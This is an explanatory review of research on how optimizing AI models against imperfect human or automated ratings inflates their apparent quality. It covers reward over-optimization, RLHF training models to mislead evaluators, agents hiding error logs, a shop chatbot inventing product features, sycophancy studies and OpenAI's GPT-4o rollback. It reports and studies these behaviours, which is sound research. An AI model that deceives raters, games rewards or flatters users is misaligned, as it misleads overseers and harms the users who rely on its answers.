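*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when people choose among options using imperfect estimates of their value. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. The choice creates this bias, because an option is more likely to be picked if its error is positive.

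The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, since the best one then often wins on merit. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, as Smith and Winkler (2007) showed when they corrected an error in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. The mistake is to take the winner's estimate at face value. The choices themselves need not be bad, as a statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), explains.

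The same thing happens when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one that a person rates highest. Let an answer's true quality be $Q$ and the rating noise be $Z$, both independent standard normals, so that the rating is $S = Q + Z$. The rater has no bias, because $Z$ averages zero. Ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest of $n$ ratings averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred). Quality and noise vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high rating:

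$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2}S, \qquad \text{expected overrating of the winner} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average rating | Winner's average quality | Overrating | Overrating if ten people rate each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.24 |

An overseer choosing from a hundred answers gets a better answer than one choosing from ten, but also overestimates its quality more.

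The last column assumes that the ten raters' errors are independent, so averaging their ratings removes most of the problem. Another remedy is to have someone new rate the winner. The new rater's errors did not affect the choice, so the new rating would correctly average 1.77 for the best of a hundred. A third remedy is to shrink the ratings toward the average, here by half. Mudd (2025) proposes a more elaborate shrinkage method for companies that run many online experiments and use the same data both to pick the winning changes and to estimate their effects.

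So selection alone misleads only people who rely on the original ratings. If new evaluators also overrate a trained model's outputs, something other than favorable random errors in those ratings must be responsible.

### What a model can learn from ratings

Human ratings are noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, received ratings spanning the entire scale. But a reward model fitted to many ratings mostly averages out the noise. It keeps whatever it can predict from the output, including errors such as the earlier judge's preference for long answers.

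A reward model fitted to too few ratings will still pick up accidental patterns from the noise in them, and the resulting errors stay the same for the rest of the training run. In this way, a diffuse error among raters can become a systematic error in the reward model.

Some systematic errors are harmless. If a rater gives every output ten points too many, the bias is large and favorable, but the ranking of outputs is still correct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect reward need not make a model worse. A systematic error matters only if it is larger for some outputs than for others. Confident wording is a plausible source of such errors. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without measuring it, that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training favors assertion. Agreement with the user is another plausible source, covered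 in the next section.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with a reward that looks sound at first. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt. The first two are common (49% each) and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare (2%) and has an acceptability of 0.4, but it alone has a feature that impresses raters. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability, plus 0.4 if the feature is present, so the three answers get rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

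| Optimization | Share of the third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Light ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Medium ($\lambda = 0.05$) | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Heavy ($\lambda = 0.02$) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimization improves the model because it mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, but heavy optimization shifts it to the third. The average reward starts well below the average acceptability and ends above it, so the error changes from unfavorable to favorable even though the reward is calculated the same way throughout. Testing the reward on the original outputs would have revealed little wrong with it, because it correctly ranks the two answers that make up 98% of them.

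### Over-optimization of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and called them "gold". They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained and tested smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

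The curves were regular enough to predict. Let $d$ be the distance between the optimized model and the original, defined as the square root of the KL divergence (the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of the previous section). The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held when they tried 60,000.

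The kind of noise behind the optimizer's curse can't explain the fall. If quality and noise are normally distributed, an answer's expected quality always increases with its rating, though more slowly than the rating itself. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization leads to answers unlike the ones the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

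Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They warn that more capable systems may actively manipulate the reward. Penalizing distance from the original model had roughly the same effect as stopping training early.

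The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences between answers. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization in these methods and may have made it worse.

Developers can train a new reward model on fresh ratings as the outputs change. If they cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an improvement of $\beta d \log k$, so going from two rounds to four gains only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work that also found diminishing returns. Fresh ratings correct the reward model where it differs from the raters, but if the raters are wrong about the new outputs, the new reward model will learn their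 errors too. Gao and colleagues could not detect such errors in their experiment, because they treated the source of the labels as the truth.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it trained a model. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the verdicts to train other models to write stories. A larger judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the reference. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained models that wrote better stories.

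One model trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, a rating based on head-to-head wins, as in chess, but fell to 501 by the end of the run. A model trained by the same kind of judge without the extra training in judging ended at 542. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The result is further limited because the reference agreed with the Reddit preferences on only 79% of held-out pairs, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the result fits the three-answer example, where the developer could learn little from a test on ordinary outputs about what heavy optimization would find.

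### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

A reward model can be fooled by outputs that no person would accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether training also makes people's errors more favorable. The first task used QuALITY, the set of story questions from the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. The correct answers came from several people who had read the story without a time limit. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct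 only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which was meant to resemble how people check code. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

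| Task and reward | False approval rate, before / after | Judgments that were wrong, before / after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, human judgments | 41.0% / 65.1% | 42.9% / 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% / 70.2% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% / 47.9% | 31.3% / 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The paper's abstract reports that false approvals rose by "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS, but these are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. Gizmodo read the APPS figure as meaning that evaluators were 18 percent more likely to approve incorrect code, which greatly understates the effect. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

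Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both models, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The optimizer's curse doesn't explain it either, because these evaluators were judging the outputs for the first time and didn't know which model had produced them.

On QuALITY, the trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing than the original model's, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. On APPS, its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

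### A disputed experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found problems with the training. On QuALITY, the software cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment, they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, training could improve little except the model's persuasiveness.

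Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full stories to both the model and the judge, and had the model reason before answering. The reward still rose during training, but accuracy rose with it, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to incomplete stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention this.

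The critique covers only one of the three training setups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. Higher accuracy doesn't rule out a higher false approval rate. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in their version, while the false approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Evaluators would then accept wrong answers on about 20% of all questions, down from 24%, even though they would catch a smaller share of the wrong answers.

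The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the software also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not rerun that experiment with these flaws fixed.

Together, the two papers support the claim that training can make people approve more wrong answers when it rewards how an answer looks and gives the model little chance to be right. This is narrower than the claim in the original title. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that systems trained on users' reactions have done so. But they dispute that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

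### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters often have limited information even when the software works. For example, an agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does in such cases. It assumes that the rater values the right things and makes noisy choices in a well-understood way, and that the developer can collect unlimited comparisons. The only defect is that the rater sees part of what happened and has to guess the rest.

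Let $G$ be the true value of what the agent did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the rater expects, given what the rater saw. The overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Write $J$ for the average true value of an agent's behavior and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value. RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, comparing the resulting agent with one that is truly optimal:

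- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- *Overjustification* means that the agent has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value, so it pays too much to make a good impression.

The paper illustrates the first with an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages in the log a rater reads. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one −1 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts fail. If the agent leaves errors visible, its average score is 0, which is what its work is worth. If it suppresses them, a failure leaves an empty log, and the rater has to guess whether the agent failed or never tried. A rater who puts a 20% chance on a hidden failure scores an empty log −0.2. The average score becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.2) = 0.4$, although the work is no better.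 In the paper's version, hiding errors carries a penalty, so the agent has no incentive to do it if the rater is suspicious enough.

A second example of overjustification involves an installation that normally leaves no message when it succeeds. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 1, but having to read a long report of its success lowers that value by 0.3. A rater who thinks there is only a 40% chance that an empty log means success scores it 0.4. The agent can earn 0.7 by producing the long report, so training favors the report, even though the rater would be better off without it. Making the rater much more trusting wouldn't be a good fix, because an agent that skips the installation leaves the same empty log and would get the same score.

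The paper's main theorem says that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, without randomness, an agent that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly optimal agent that RLHF would not choose. The reason takes one line. Since $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, averaging gives

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- .$$

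The RLHF agent has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher. This means overestimation went up, underestimation went down, or both.

In the terms used here, $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ is the rater's bias. By the theorem, training moves this bias in the favorable direction, but not necessarily far enough to make it favorable. Lang and colleagues give an example of a suboptimal agent that is still better than it looks. They already assume unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would change nothing. In simulations, the agent's behavior switched between honest and misleading almost exactly where the theory predicted. A possible remedy is to model what the rater believes, which worked in three of four simulated cases.

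### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Advice is often hard to judge because its consequences come later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask. When customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, their satisfaction rose during training, but the actual value of their purchases fell until the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

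The researchers then let the customer see a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation. Satisfaction and actual value now rose together. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot can't influence it by what it tells the customer. A language model simulated the customers who gave the training feedback, so their errors may differ from people's. However, in a separate study with human participants, the chatbots trained with hindsight gave more useful advice and left people more satisfied.

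A follow-up by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how the models trained on immediate ratings had changed. The researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the feature a customer had asked for:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
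| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the chatbot always knows the facts and half of the products have the feature, a claim that a product has it would be right 88% of the time before training and 59% after. A customer who kept trusting the claims as much as before would make a large favorable error. After training, the model's internal probabilities still tracked the facts better than its statements did. These are the same models as in *RLHS*, so the result adds detail about the mechanism but isn't independent evidence for it.

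In experiments from 2025 and 2026, approval and correctness diverged in the simulated shop and for many of Raychev and colleagues' story writers, but rose together in Chandna and colleagues' corrected version of QuALITY. This difference would make sense if a model learns to look correct rather than be correct when the judge can't see the facts or when optimization goes too far. None of these three experiments measured how often people accept a current model's mistakes before and after its training.

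### Automatic checks and penalties for confident mistakes

The incentive to mislead should disappear if the reward depends on correctness. Wen and colleagues tried this by basing the reward on the true QuALITY answers and the full set of APPS tests. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. On QuALITY, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, because training had not rewarded the model for explaining well. On APPS, evaluators became better calibrated.

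An automatic check has to cover what matters, though. The original APPS reward was also automatic, but training against two easy tests produced programs that passed easy tests, including ones the evaluators wrote later. Other automatic scores can fail the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised the measured quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by having it imitate the expected vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

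Another option is to penalize confident mistakes more heavily than admissions of ignorance. Suppose that an approved answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a rejected answer costs $w$ points. If the overseer never errs, answering pays off only when the model's chance $p$ of being right is above $w/(1+w)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. But if the overseer accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers (and all right ones), a wrong answer earns $f - w(1-f)$ on average, and answering pays off whenever

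$$p + (1-p)\,[\,f - w(1-f)\,] > 0 .$$

Wen and colleagues measured a false approval rate of 46.7% before training with the Chatbot Arena reward and 70.2% afterward. With the same penalty, the first rate lowers the threshold from 75% to 53%, and the second lowers it to 16%. If the overseer accepted more than three quarters of wrong answers, a confident guess would be worth making however unlikely it was to be right.

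## What does sycophancy show about overseers' errors?

Sycophancy shows that the same ratings can contain a diffuse error about one thing and a systematic error about another. When a model tells people on both sides of a dispute that they are right, their errors about the dispute go in opposite directions and may cancel out. But both sides overrate the model, and adding more raters like them doesn't correct that error.

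### How preference data reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to connect sycophancy to human ratings in detail. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged an argument more positively if the user claimed to like it. They also tended to back down when a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

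To see whether ratings could be responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, and people also favored truthful responses. The effects were small, with each feature changing the chance that people preferred a response by at most about six percentage points.

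A lean that small can still have a large effect after training. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 56% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A standard reward model turns this into a reward difference of $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$. With the light optimization of the earlier three-answer example ($\lambda = 0.1$), training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{2.4} \approx 11$. A model that went along with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training would do so 74% of the time afterward. But a model that did so only 0.1% of the time would reach only about 1%, because its starting odds were so low.

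Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when ratings produce such a reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they compare answers $a$ that agree with it and answers $c$ that correct it, and average the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{a,c}\left[\log \frac{P(a \succ c)}{P(c \succ a)}\right].$$

If the reward model can fit the raters' choices, it favors agreement on average exactly when $B$ is positive. $B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, $B$ is about −0.09 and the reward favors correction on average. So training seems most likely to reward agreement with mistakes that raters don't find glaring.

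Shapira and colleagues then checked publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Two kinds of sycophancy decreased when they selected answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning.

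Human ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 versions of small open models, from before to after the training that turns them into assistants. All the versions from before this training already shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every later version gave in more often. The later training included imitation of example answers as well as preference data, so ratings may not be the only cause of this increase either.

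### What people think of a model that takes their side

Sharma and colleagues inferred what raters reward from existing data. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested it with experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site. The average gap on these questions was 48 points, so the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

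The models also sided with the user in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. For statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, the rate was 47%. The figures for advice questions and harmful actions exclude responses that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which were the majority. On the advice questions, the typical model gave a clear verdict less than a third of the time.

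The three experiments had 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the difference endorsement made on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

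| Participant's judgment | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| The response was good | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
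| The adviser is capable | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| The adviser has integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| I would come back | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Rows three to five matter more for oversight than the first two, which concern the participants' own conduct and got most of the attention. People thought an adviser had more integrity when it took their side whatever they had done, and they often described such models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more influenced by it.

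Skepticism about AI did not protect participants from this influence. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher than those who believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced both groups' views of the conflict about equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a similar result with 2,800 participants, some of whom saw a warning about sycophancy above the chat. The warning changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. Warnings might therefore make people's ratings of a model more accurate, but not their beliefs about their own conflicts.

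The published criticism of Cheng and colleagues is mostly about the human baseline. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that training on user preferences predictably leads to sycophancy, but argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title that no single baseline is right because people use AI in several roles. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline.

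Meng's objection to the 49-point figure is reasonable, since a user's friends would probably take the user's side more often than strangers do. The objection doesn't affect the experiments, which compared randomly assigned groups. Their main weakness is that they had no neutral condition, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. The higher ratings could mean that people overrate a flatterer, underrate a critic, or both. Which of these is true makes little difference in training, because preference data only record which of two responses people liked better.

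### Two raters on opposite sides

Suppose that two flatmates, Ana and Ben, are equally to blame for a quarrel. Ana thinks that 30% of the blame is hers, while Ben thinks that 70% of it is Ana's. Each describes the quarrel to a sycophantic model, which agrees with whoever is asking. Ana then lowers her estimate of her own share to 20%, and Ben raises his estimate of Ana's share to 80%. Each also estimates the chance that the model would have objected if they had been mostly in the wrong. The true chance is 10%, but both are impressed with the model and say 80%.

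| Question | Truth | Ana | Ben | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's share of the blame | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 900 |
| Chance that the model would object | 10% | 80% | 80% | +70 | 4,900 |

The model has made both of them more wrong about the quarrel, but the average of their beliefs about it is still exactly right. Their average belief about the model is 70 points too favorable. Because they share this bias, surveying more people from both sides would not remove it, though it would average out the errors about the quarrel.

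An honest model would have told both of them to share the blame. If they resented this and put its chance of objecting at 50% when it was really 90%, they would make an unfavorable error of 40 points. A developer who collected their preferences would then find that both preferred the sycophantic model.

Some notation shows why the two errors behave differently. Let $s$ be the rater's side in a dispute and $m$ the side the model takes, each either +1 or −1. The rater's belief about the dispute moves in the direction of $m$, and the rater's opinion of the model moves in the direction of $s \times m$, which is positive when they agree. A model that always takes the same side pleases half of an evenly divided group and annoys the other half, so $s \times m$ averages zero and the model's lean doesn't raise its average rating. A sycophantic model sets $m = s$, so $m$ averages zero and the group's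 beliefs about the dispute don't shift in either direction on average, but $s \times m = s^2 = 1$ for every rater, so they all think better of the model.

The errors about the dispute cancel only if raters divide evenly. If 80% of them are on one side, $m$ averages 0.6, and if everyone shares a misconception, the errors don't cancel at all. Balancing the prompts doesn't fix the ratings either. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favor agreement on prompts from both sides of an issue, so a reward model can learn to reward agreement with the user whatever the user thinks.

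Having someone other than the user rate the response might help. If the model agrees with a user on side $u$, and the rater's side $s$ is unrelated to $u$, then $s \times u$ averages zero, and this part of the error becomes diffuse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models than ratings by others, but they haven't tested this. Independent raters could still prefer a response because it sounds supportive or persuades them. Sharma and colleagues had people other than the user compare convincing defenses of the user's misconception with corrections of it. These raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model preferred the defense 45% of the time.

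Real models do side with both parties in conflicts like Ana and Ben's. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of sycophancy, includes conflicts in which one party was at fault, told from each party's perspective. In 48% of these conflicts, on average across 11 models, the model told both parties that they were not in the wrong. A tester who sees both conversations can spot this without knowing which party was at fault, as long as one of them was. Ana and Ben can't, because each sees only one conversation.

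### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after users had approved it. The update, which finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. One of its several changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

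Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's release checks also included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' few subjective impressions against the good test results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

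By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

The trial with users could not have been a good check on the new reward signal, because both measured whether people liked the responses to their own prompts. If users like being agreed with, a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident. The automated tests could also have missed the problem if they didn't include pressure from a user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared versions of an assistant instructed to be more or less sycophantic. All the versions did about equally well on general knowledge, and the more sycophantic ones became less accurate only when a user put pressure on them.

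The expert testers were instead judging whether the model followed OpenAI's written principles, which probably helped them notice something. But OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have vague doubts about updates that turn out fine, so we can't judge from this case alone how much weight such doubts deserve.

Afterward, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

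### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Open flattery has decreased, at least in OpenAI's models, but subtler forms of sycophancy are still common. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues that scored overt praise and sycophancy in long ChatGPT conversations. On a scale where 3 is the most intense, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. OpenAI's own measure fell even more, from 14.5 for GPT-4o to 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, according to Wizwand's benchmark listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction.

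Klem and Peters tested four models from 2026 on conflicts from *ELEPHANT*. They counted how often a model validated a user whom others had judged at fault, softened its criticism, accepted the user's framing, or sided with both parties to the same conflict. They sent identical prompts through the programming interface (API) that developers use and the chat websites that the public uses.

| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the public website |
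|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These rates combine behaviors that are not equally serious. Softened criticism may be polite, but siding with both parties in a conflict is harder to excuse. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% on the website, compared with the 2025 average of 48% for 11 models. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website than through the API.

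Flattery may have decreased more than subtler forms of sycophancy because people notice it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They recognized the increasing sycophancy, and in most conditions they found responses warmest when the AI validated them but stayed balanced. If raters reward warmth, training would favor mild validation over gushing praise, and mild validation is harder to recognize as a fault.

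How sycophantic a model seems also depends on the topic and the measure. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways of defining sycophancy for measurement, and Klem and Peters mention two benchmarks that rank the same models in opposite orders.

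Researchers' choice of interface can bias their beliefs about models. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through the API. For three of the four models in the table, someone relying on API tests would underestimate the public version's sycophancy by 10 to 18 percentage points. For DeepSeek's model, they would overestimate it by about 8 points.

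## Do developers' safety assessments make models look better behaved than they are?

In the best-documented case, a developer's assessment made its model look moderately better behaved than it was. OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and its typical forecast was about two thirds of the rate it later measured, although most of the error was scatter rather than consistent underestimation. Nobody can check claims about catastrophic risk against a measured rate. Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but they found the evidence weaker than the company's argument needed.

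### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

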